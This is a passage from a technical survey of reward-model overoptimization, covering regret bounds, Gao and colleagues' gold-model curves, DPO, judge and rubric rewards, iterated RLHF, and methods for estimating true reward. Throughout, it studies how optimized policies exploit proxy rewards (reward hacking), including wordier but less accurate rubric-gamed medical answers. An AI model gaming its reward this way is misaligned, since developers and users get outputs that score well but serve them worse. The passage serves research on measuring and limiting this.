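Any of the penalties prevents most of the damage. Much of the remaining difference between them comes from penalizing visit counts, since KL on visit counts also did well on the insulin pump task (−48.9) and did better than chi-squared on the pandemic task (−10.2). In RLHF, where only the type of divergence differs, chi-squared is ahead by 0.13, but this is weak evidence for switching because the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. The researchers also chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't see.

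### What practitioners can't check

These bounds require several numbers, some easier to obtain than others. A developer can compute the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers, and so can estimate the optimized policy's own coverage coefficient by sampling from it. But the best n and the best β depend on the coefficient of the best policy, and nobody has that policy. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) run into the same problem in *Privacy Without Regret*, which adds random noise to the proxy scores in best-of-n to protect privacy. The required noise doesn't reduce true reward as long as the privacy requirement is loose enough, but they note that the threshold depends on the same coefficient and so can't be verified in practice.

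Developers also can't observe the tail of the error. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves its guarantees for light-tailed noise and errors with a fixed limit on every answer, and leaves heavy tails to future work. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the upper tail of the proxy scores, which developers can observe. The method estimates the tail's shape for each prompt and uses it to decide whether to behave more like best-of-n or more like the chi-squared method. (Here a heavy tail means that many answers score near the maximum, which differs from the definition above.) The method beat fixed strategies across several tasks, but developers still can't tell from the scores which high-scoring answers deserve them.

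Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the regret of KL-penalized training, counting the penalty as part of the reward. Their bound is 1/(2τ) times the variance of the error on a chosen set of answers, times a factor for how well that set covers the policies that training might produce. Because the bound uses the variance, a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm, so the rewards need no normalizing. To control the coverage factor, however, they assume that the true reward lies within a known distance of the proxy, which they say "typically cannot be verified".

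The calculations above used the exact reference error, but a tester can only estimate it from a sample. A sample of 1,000 answers from the A/B/C reference policy will probably miss C, which makes the measured error zero and the measured correlation 1. Every bound based on those figures implies that optimization is perfectly safe, and the recommended penalty is zero.

A careful tester would allow for mistakes the sample could have missed. After 1,000 answers without a mistake, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the share of answers with mistakes is still 0.3%. If a mistake could be as large as 15, the reference error could be as high as 0.67, and the bound for best-of-43 rises to 5.4. That bound is too weak to be useful, and it still depends on a guess about the largest possible mistake. The tester would need about 30,000 answers from the reference policy to have a 95% chance of seeing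 C at least once, compared with about 700 from best-of-43.

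## How true reward rises and falls in best-of-n and RLHF experiments

Bounds give an upper limit on how much true reward an optimizer could lose. To find out how much it actually loses, researchers have to measure the true reward at many points during optimization. Human ratings are usually too expensive for this, because the changes in quality can be small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters, and many later studies have copied their design.

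### The gold-model experiment

The stand-in, called a gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters in this experiment, and its score counted as the true reward by definition. A GPT-3 model fine-tuned on answers written by people produced pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used two optimizers, best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method.

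The gold model is larger than any of the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and that making the gold model much larger than the proxies recreates this gap between the preferences and the network.

One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiment is the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the proxy scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. By n = 30,000 the answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Gold scores for a single prompt can vary erratically like this, but the average over many prompts rises smoothly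 and then falls.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the reference policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy's average is zero and scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1. Gold reward then followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

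A higher α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a higher β makes it start falling sooner. Both numbers depend on the optimizer and the proxy.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score, but that is the distance at the peak.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

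Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, while α is 0.5 and β is 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL, nats | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.72 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20 | – | – | 0.90 (peak) |
| 60 | – | – | 0.70 |
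| 148 | – | – | 0 |

With these numbers, a KL of 16 nats would be nearly ideal for reinforcement learning but would erase best-of-n's entire gain. Best-of-n always loses its whole gain at four times the KL where its true reward peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

The formulas also give reachable-policy regret. Once best-of-n has passed its peak at distance d*, the regret is β(d − d*)², so a small overshoot loses little true reward, but doubling the overshoot quadruples the loss. In the example, the regret is 0.04 at n = 1,000 and 0.27 at n = 60,000.

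The peak is harder to predict for reinforcement learning, because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. If the real β in the example were 0.18 instead of 0.20, the best-of-n peak would move from 4.0 to 4.9 nats, but the reinforcement-learning peak would move from 20 to 35 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the low-KL part of each run and compared it with the rest. This is a weaker test, because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite, but a version with a finite slope there extrapolated substantially worse.

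### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues link α and β to two kinds of error in the proxy. The simpler kind is random noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among answers that the proxy scores a given amount above average, the true reward is above average by only a fraction of that amount:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

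If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, the true reward rises by 80% of the proxy's gain. With noise of this kind, the true reward still rises whenever the proxy does, at any amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score as the effect of noise.

They explain the fall differently, attributing it mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and the proxy keeps rewarding extra length after it stops helping. On this account, β measures how badly the proxy fails outside its training distribution. The A/B/C proxy is an extreme case because it has no noise on A or B, and its entire failure comes from an answer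 that the reference policy almost never gives.

This is a sensible interpretation of the curves, but the experiment didn't test it separately. It also fits one result poorly. Larger proxies should be less noisy and so have a higher α, yet in reinforcement learning α was nearly the same for every proxy size.

The models in these experiments weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the authors warn that the curves may break down for models that are.

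### What moves the peak

As proxies grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the best-of-n example above, halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 4 to 16 nats.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

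Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The researchers tried only these two sizes, so they could have missed a weak trend.

They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. Their best-of-1,000 results gave weak evidence for this. If the pattern held in general, a developer could choose between proxies using only samples from the reference policy. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different policy outcomes.

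Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, so their plots of gold reward against KL looked very different. Without a KL penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

The two methods looked far more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had earlier found something similar with human labelers, who judged summaries from best-of-n and PPO to be of similar quality when the average proxy reward was the same, although the PPO policy was further from the starting model. So proxy reward may be a better common scale than KL for comparing optimizers,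 at least with the same proxy and starting model. It doesn't work in every case, because in the A/B/C example best-of-16 and a tilted policy have nearly equal proxy rewards but very different true rewards.

Surprisingly, Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping training early. With a stronger penalty, the policy settled closer to the reference policy, but its gold reward was about the same as an unpenalized run's at the same KL. Its proxy reward was higher, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. Lambert (2025) says the opposite in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could depend heavily on training settings, so it's a poor reason to abandon the penalty.

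A KL budget that suits one model may not suit another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that KL-penalized training of the open model Pythia 6.9B stayed stable while using only a small KL budget, and concludes that usable budgets depend on the model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward peaked at about the same KL for both policies, but the two came from one model family and shared a training recipe.

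### The same shape without a reward model

Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which starts from the formula for the tilted policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r̂(y) = τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers. Any policy π therefore implies a proxy reward, and DPO adjusts the policy until that implied reward predicts the raters' choices. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, it minimizes

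−log σ(τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − τ log(π(y′)/π₀(y′)))

This is supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons. The policy need not generate answers during training, and no optimizer searches for high scores, so one might expect no overoptimization.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implied rewards. For each method they tried seven values of τ and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose with KL and then fell for all three methods, although IPO was less prone to the decline. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best a quarter of the way through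 the first pass over the data, so in those runs the decline began before training had covered most of the comparisons.

The researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, the kind of curve Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n. The data therefore support the finding that win rates rise and then fall, and the choice of d as the scale, but they don't show which of the two formulas fits better.

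Larger models overoptimized less here, and the 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO the policy also supplies the reward, so a larger policy means a larger proxy.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that don't appear in the comparisons. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and one rater prefers the first while another prefers the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability, whether each gets 50% or each gets almost nothing and a third, unrated answer gets nearly everything. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The comparisons don't constrain a reward model's scores for unrated answers either,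 but in DPO an error in the implied reward directly changes the policy.

### Judges and rubrics

Newer proxies are often language models that judge answers. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. They then used these judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO, which keeps collecting judgments on new pairs from the current policy. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the results on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings.

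Larger judges generally produced better policies, and increasing the judge's size still helped when it was already larger than the policy it trained. In many runs, the policy's quality peaked and then fell before training ended. Policies trained by judges that reasoned before answering lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by judges that gave only a verdict.

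Policy size mattered more than it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest policies were near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL distance, so larger policies may follow a similar curve but cover the same KL distance in fewer steps.

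In a separate set of runs, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. Over that range, too little optimization was evidently a bigger problem than too much. A developer who chose the strongest penalty for safety would have given up most of the improvement.

Other developers reward answers for meeting a written list of criteria, called a rubric. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on questions outside the training domain peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The proxy score kept climbing to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In a science experiment, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak. A rubric makes a reward easier to inspect, but it doesn't prevent overoptimization.

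### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found tidy trends for proxy size but not for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

√min(log M, K)

Their model treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of those answers relevant. The comparisons are chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. Under these assumptions, they prove that no method can gain more than

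σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum.

The first half applies the entropy inequality behind the earlier KL bounds to the true reward instead of the proxy's error. For normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound and gives σ√(2K). This limit on the gain at a given distance from the reference policy holds even with a perfect proxy.

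The second half of the argument is based on the number of answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, a policy picks the answer with the highest reward among roughly 2pM normal draws, whose expected value is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

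The bound is nearly achievable with a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and returns the best-ranked one, which uses at most K nats. When K and the amount of relevant data are both large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, because counting each answer's wins recovers almost the same ranking.

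In practice, K should grow like log(pM). Although p is unknown, each tenfold increase in comparisons allows K to rise by about 2.3 nats, whatever the value of p. For best-of-n, where KL is close to log n − 1, n can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the returns diminish quickly. If p is 0.01, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain only from 3.9σ to 4.5σ.

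To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For every proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which the gold reward was highest, then fitted a straight line to those peaks against √log M. They repeated this with an approximation to the tilted policy in place of best-of-n.

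| Proxy and labels (best-of-n unless stated) | R² with √log M | R² with log M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 4 billion, no noise, tilted policy | 0.970 | 0.963 |

Across all settings, R² was 97% to 99% with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% when noise flipped a third of them. Straight-line growth in M or √M fitted much worse. But for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M. The two are hard to separate over this range because √log M only goes from 2.5 to 3.6.

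These fits support the log M part of the formula but don't test the K part, because the researchers used the gold model to pick the best n for each proxy. They trained no policies. They added comparisons by adding prompts, 300 comparisons at a time, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

The theory doesn't explain the fall in true reward either. Its proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward. Using more KL than the data support would then be useless but harmless. Real proxies overrate some unfamiliar answers, so a KL budget above log(pM) is risky in practice.

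### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

If the proxy fails on answers it never saw in training, an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the optimized policy's answers, retrain the proxy and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of this iterated RLHF. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy, gives a gold reward of

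k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The gain over a single round is βd log k. In the reinforcement-learning example, at the original peak, a second round would add 0.62 to the gold reward, a third 0.36 and a fourth 0.26. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. It can't hold for unlimited k, because the formula fails at very short distances.

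Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and most methods gained little after the third. Every method they tried still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

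Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold reward fell below zero, while fourth-round policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero. Averaging the proxies from different rounds helped less than pooling their data, although the difference was small with the larger proxies.

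Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. A policy that instead continued from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The proxy had improved by then, but the policy didn't recover, partly because its answers had become less varied and gave further training few alternatives to learn from.

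Wolf and colleagues gave every round a full 6,000 training steps, while Gao and colleagues' prediction is about dividing a fixed distance into shorter rounds, so the experiment doesn't quite test that prediction. Its results still suggest that a team continuing from the same policy should stop each round before the gold reward peaks.

### The gold model is a proxy too

All of these curves show a gold model's scores for the answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design captures the mismatch between the proxy and its labels, but not between the labels and what people want. They also point out that reward models may make correlated mistakes. If the gold model, like the proxy, overrates confident or lengthy answers, its score keeps rising while human readers become less satisfied, and the real peak comes earlier than the measured one. If the gold model underrates good but unusual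 answers, the real peak would come later than the measured one.

The story-writing experiment shows how uncertain a gold rating can be. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes on stories written by people. They had no similar check against human votes for the stories their policies wrote. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. A different large judge also compared policies trained by verdict-only judges with those trained by reasoning judges. It preferred the verdict-only side in just 42 of 80 cases, although the gold judge had usually rated that side higher.

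Using stronger judges doesn't remove the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated a medical model with a panel of three leading language models. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. If the panel's rubric score had been used as the gold reward, this training run would have looked like a success.

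## Estimating reward error on reachable policies

In the gold-model experiments, a second reward model could score as many answers as the researchers liked. A team with a real task has to pay for trusted labels, such as careful human ratings or checks against an answer key, so it matters which answers the team labels.

The team first names the optimizer and the strengths it might use, for example best-of-n up to n = 256, or one PPO recipe with a copy of the policy saved every 50 steps. The team can use the number of comparisons the proxy was trained on to help choose a sensible KL range. At each strength, the team samples answers from the resulting policy, obtains trusted labels for them, and averages the labels and the proxy scores separately. If the average label falls while the average proxy score rises, the size of the fall estimates reachable-policy regret. Regret uses the proxy only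 to rank policies, so the proxy's arbitrary zero point and scale don't affect it.

### One pool of answers for every n

The obvious way to test best-of-100 is to draw 100 answers, label the winner, and repeat. This wastes nearly all the answers, and testing best-of-50 means starting again. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering model that browses the web, gives a better method. Draw N answers once and sort them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The answer in position i wins a batch of n if the other n − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 positions below it. Its chance of winning a randomly chosen batch is therefore

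wᵢ = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate of best-of-n's true reward is the sum of wᵢ times the label of answer i. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many pools. Gao and colleagues used it for all their best-of-n curves.

Suppose a pool has five answers, and the proxy's favourite is actually the worst.

| Proxy score | True reward | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 5 |
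|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Estimated proxy reward** | | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| **Estimated true reward** | | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The estimated true reward peaks at n = 2, and the estimated regret up to n = 5 is 0.39. But the estimate at n = 5 is based on a single label.

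In a large pool, most answers don't need a label. With N = 1,000 and n = 100, the 50 highest-scoring answers carry more than 99% of the weight. The binomial coefficients are very large at this size, but *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that cancels the large factors.

The labels must not come from the scores that picked the winner, because those scores tend to overstate its reward. If 100 equally good answers get scores with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the highest score is on average 2.5 above the true reward. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies this problem for a judge that scores each answer K times. Its method picks the winner using K − 1 of the scores, evaluates it with the remaining one, and repeats this until each score has been held out once. Shah and Li prove that a fixed table of K scores per answer allows an unbiased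 estimate only if the selection uses fewer than K of them. The selection can use all K if the winner then gets a fresh score. They also warn that tied answers must share their weight equally, because otherwise the order in which they are listed affects the result.

Even a clean split removes only the judge's random noise, not its systematic mistakes. WebGPT took its labels from a second reward model trained on separate data. The resulting predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the paper expected them to be too high at large n, because optimization would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

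### What 1,000 samples miss

In the A/B/C example, a pool of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no C. The table shows the estimates from a pool with no C and from a pool with exactly one.

| n | Actual true reward | Estimate with no C in the pool | Estimate with one C in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 1.00 | −10 |

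At n = 1,000 the estimator is still unbiased, since a roughly 90% chance of 1 and a roughly 10% chance of −10 average to about −0.05. But a team with one pool sees only one of those numbers, most likely the perfect score. If the team assumes that the flat curve continues, it will expect a true reward of 1 at n = 10,000, but the actual value is −5.95. Even a pool of 10,000 answers misses C 37% of the time.

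Using many prompts helps if each has its own rare bad answer. With 500 such prompts and 1,000 samples per prompt, about 48 pools would contain a C. At n = 1,000, only the top answer in each pool needs a label, so 500 labels would reveal the problem. Those labels would reveal much less if only one prompt in a thousand had a bad answer.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only one labelled answer per prompt. If no scores tie, best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the reference policy to produce an answer that outscores a share u of the reference policy's answers. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate u, so the method works even if a model's provider doesn't reveal its probabilities. The method weights each label by this ratio and combines it with a predicted reward, and the resulting estimate stays valid in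 large samples even if the predictions are poor.

They tested the method on GSM8K with 3,973 labelled answers. As n grew, the weights became so uneven that these labels were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones at n = 256 and about 10 at n = 512. The usual formula for this effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the coverage coefficient. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes this connection in terms of chi-squared divergence. Without ties, best-of-n has a coverage coefficient of n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so the formula predicts 31 at n = 256.

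Choosing the n with the highest estimated accuracy is risky when there are few effective labels. For one pairing of model and reward model, every n above 1 lowered accuracy, but this rule chose a harmful n in 73% of repetitions. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the n with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement, and keeping n = 1 if no bound was above zero. This reduced harmful choices to 14%, though the figure rose to 33% when they also allowed n = 512. The cautious rule can also give a smaller improvement when the proxy is good. With another pairing, it improved accuracy by 20.6 points, while simply using n = 256 improved it by 23.7.

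### Reference samples run out under reinforcement learning

Importance weighting extends this idea to any policy. It multiplies each reference sample's label r(y) by w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), and the average of these products equals J(π) in expectation. But reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, has no fixed limit on w.

The proxy-maximizing policy at 1 nat makes C about 1,300 times as likely as it is under the reference policy and has a true reward of −1.02. C is missing from 90% of pools of 1,000 reference samples, and the weighted estimate is then about 0.29, which has the wrong sign. If C appears once, the estimate is about −13, which is far too low.

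Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting about e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, which is only three samples at 1 nat. The rule fails here because it relies on the log-weights of the new policy's answers lying near their average, the KL divergence, and C's log-weight is 7.2 rather than about 1. The coverage coefficient, 173, gives a better warning. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^KL never exceeds this coefficient but can be smaller by any amount.

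A long answer's log-weight is the sum of the log-probability changes at each token, so small changes add up. If the log-weights are roughly normal, the coverage coefficient is e^(2·KL). At a KL of 5 nats, it is about 22,000, so 100,000 labelled reference answers have an effective sample size below five. At 20 nats, where true reward peaked in the earlier reinforcement-learning illustration, even the less demanding e^KL rule gives a requirement of 485 million samples.

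Labels therefore must come from the policies along the training path. A hundred answers from the proxy-maximizing policy would include about 13 C's. Labelling only the final policy isn't enough, because regret compares it with the best earlier one. Importance weights remain useful over short distances, such as between neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). If square-root KL distances add up, as Gao and colleagues assumed, ten equal steps to 20 nats are 0.2 nats each. By the normal approximation, reweighting the labels from one checkpoint would then give an effective sample about two-thirds as large for the next.

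With many checkpoints, noise alone will make true reward appear to drop between some of them, and the largest apparent drop will overstate the regret. The team can avoid this by using half the labels to choose which two checkpoints to compare and the other half to measure the drop between them. The team then knows what happened in that run, but forecasting a run that hasn't started is harder.

### Reweighting the reward model's training data

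*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses importance weights to correct the proxy rather than measure its error. A reward model of limited size fits best where it has the most data, so even unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's answers can leave it inaccurate on the current policy's answers. The paper's method, OCRM, gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy would be likely to produce, and it needs no new answers or labels.

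OCRM starts with an ordinary reward model and trains the policy against it on 100,000 samples. It then weights each comparison by π(y)π(y′)/(π₀(y)π₀(y′)), where y and y′ are the two answers, and fits a new reward model to the weighted comparisons. It continues training the policy against the new model, with a KL penalty that measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one. It also resets PPO's value function (its running prediction of reward) and repeats these steps for two or more rounds.

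An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the comparisons and judged how often each final policy beat a reference response.

| Task and starting model | Standard reinforcement learning | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
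| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, and each of the others uses one. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Training took 653 minutes instead of 549.

These are substantial gains, but it's doubtful how much of them comes from importance weighting. The researchers' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so in the language-model experiments they limited each weight to 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. The resulting weights can't exceed about 1.002, and a comparison that has become a million times rarer still has a weight of 0.986. The new reward model therefore trains on almost the same data as the old one. In a single-seed test, moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while two full rounds of OCRM reached 68.6%.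 The clearest support for the weighting comes from a two-dimensional toy problem, where the researchers used the raw weights and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

Reweighting also can't make up for answers missing from the comparisons. If none of them includes C, no choice of weights will train the reward model to give C a low score.

### Ensembles when labels are missing

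An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. If the models disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong, so we can detect an error without a label. Averaging their scores can also cancel some of their mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much each of these can achieve. Suppose m reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ. The error of their average score has variance

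σ² · (1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m)

while their expected disagreement, the average squared gap between a member's score and the ensemble's average, is

σ² · (1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m

(The second formula assumes that no member scores a whole prompt systematically higher than the others do.) With four members and σ = 1, the two quantities move in opposite directions:

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
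|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

The ensemble that looks most confident is the least accurate. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

They also bound what best-of-n can lose by using the average score. If the average's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the earlier KL bound for such errors, with log n in place of the KL divergence, limits the largest of n errors to √(2v log n) on average. The winner's proxy score therefore overstates its quality by at most this amount on average, apart from any error shared by every answer to the prompt. The winner's quality falls short of the best answer in the batch by at most twice this amount on average, because error can both raise the winner's score and lower the best answer's score. With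 v = 0.63, the average overstatement is at most 2.4 at n = 100 and 3.4 at n = 10,000.

As with the KL bound, the ordinary variance can't replace v when the proxy has a rare, large error. On the A/B/C proxy, it would limit the overstatement at n = 10,000 to 0.64, but the actual overstatement is 9.5. A normal distribution that covers the tail needs a variance of about 12, which makes the bound 15, as large as the proxy's error on C. Afrin and Shihab warn that covariance alone doesn't establish the assumption. The bound extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved given everything the search has seen. Afrin and Shihab say the bound doesn't cover training in which that condition can fail, so it offers little assurance for reinforcement learning.

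Errors that all members share are a deeper problem because no analysis of the scores alone can detect them. If every member gives longer answers extra credit, the scores are the same as they would be if longer answers really were better by that amount and the members were right. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case by showing that adding any function h(y) to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged.

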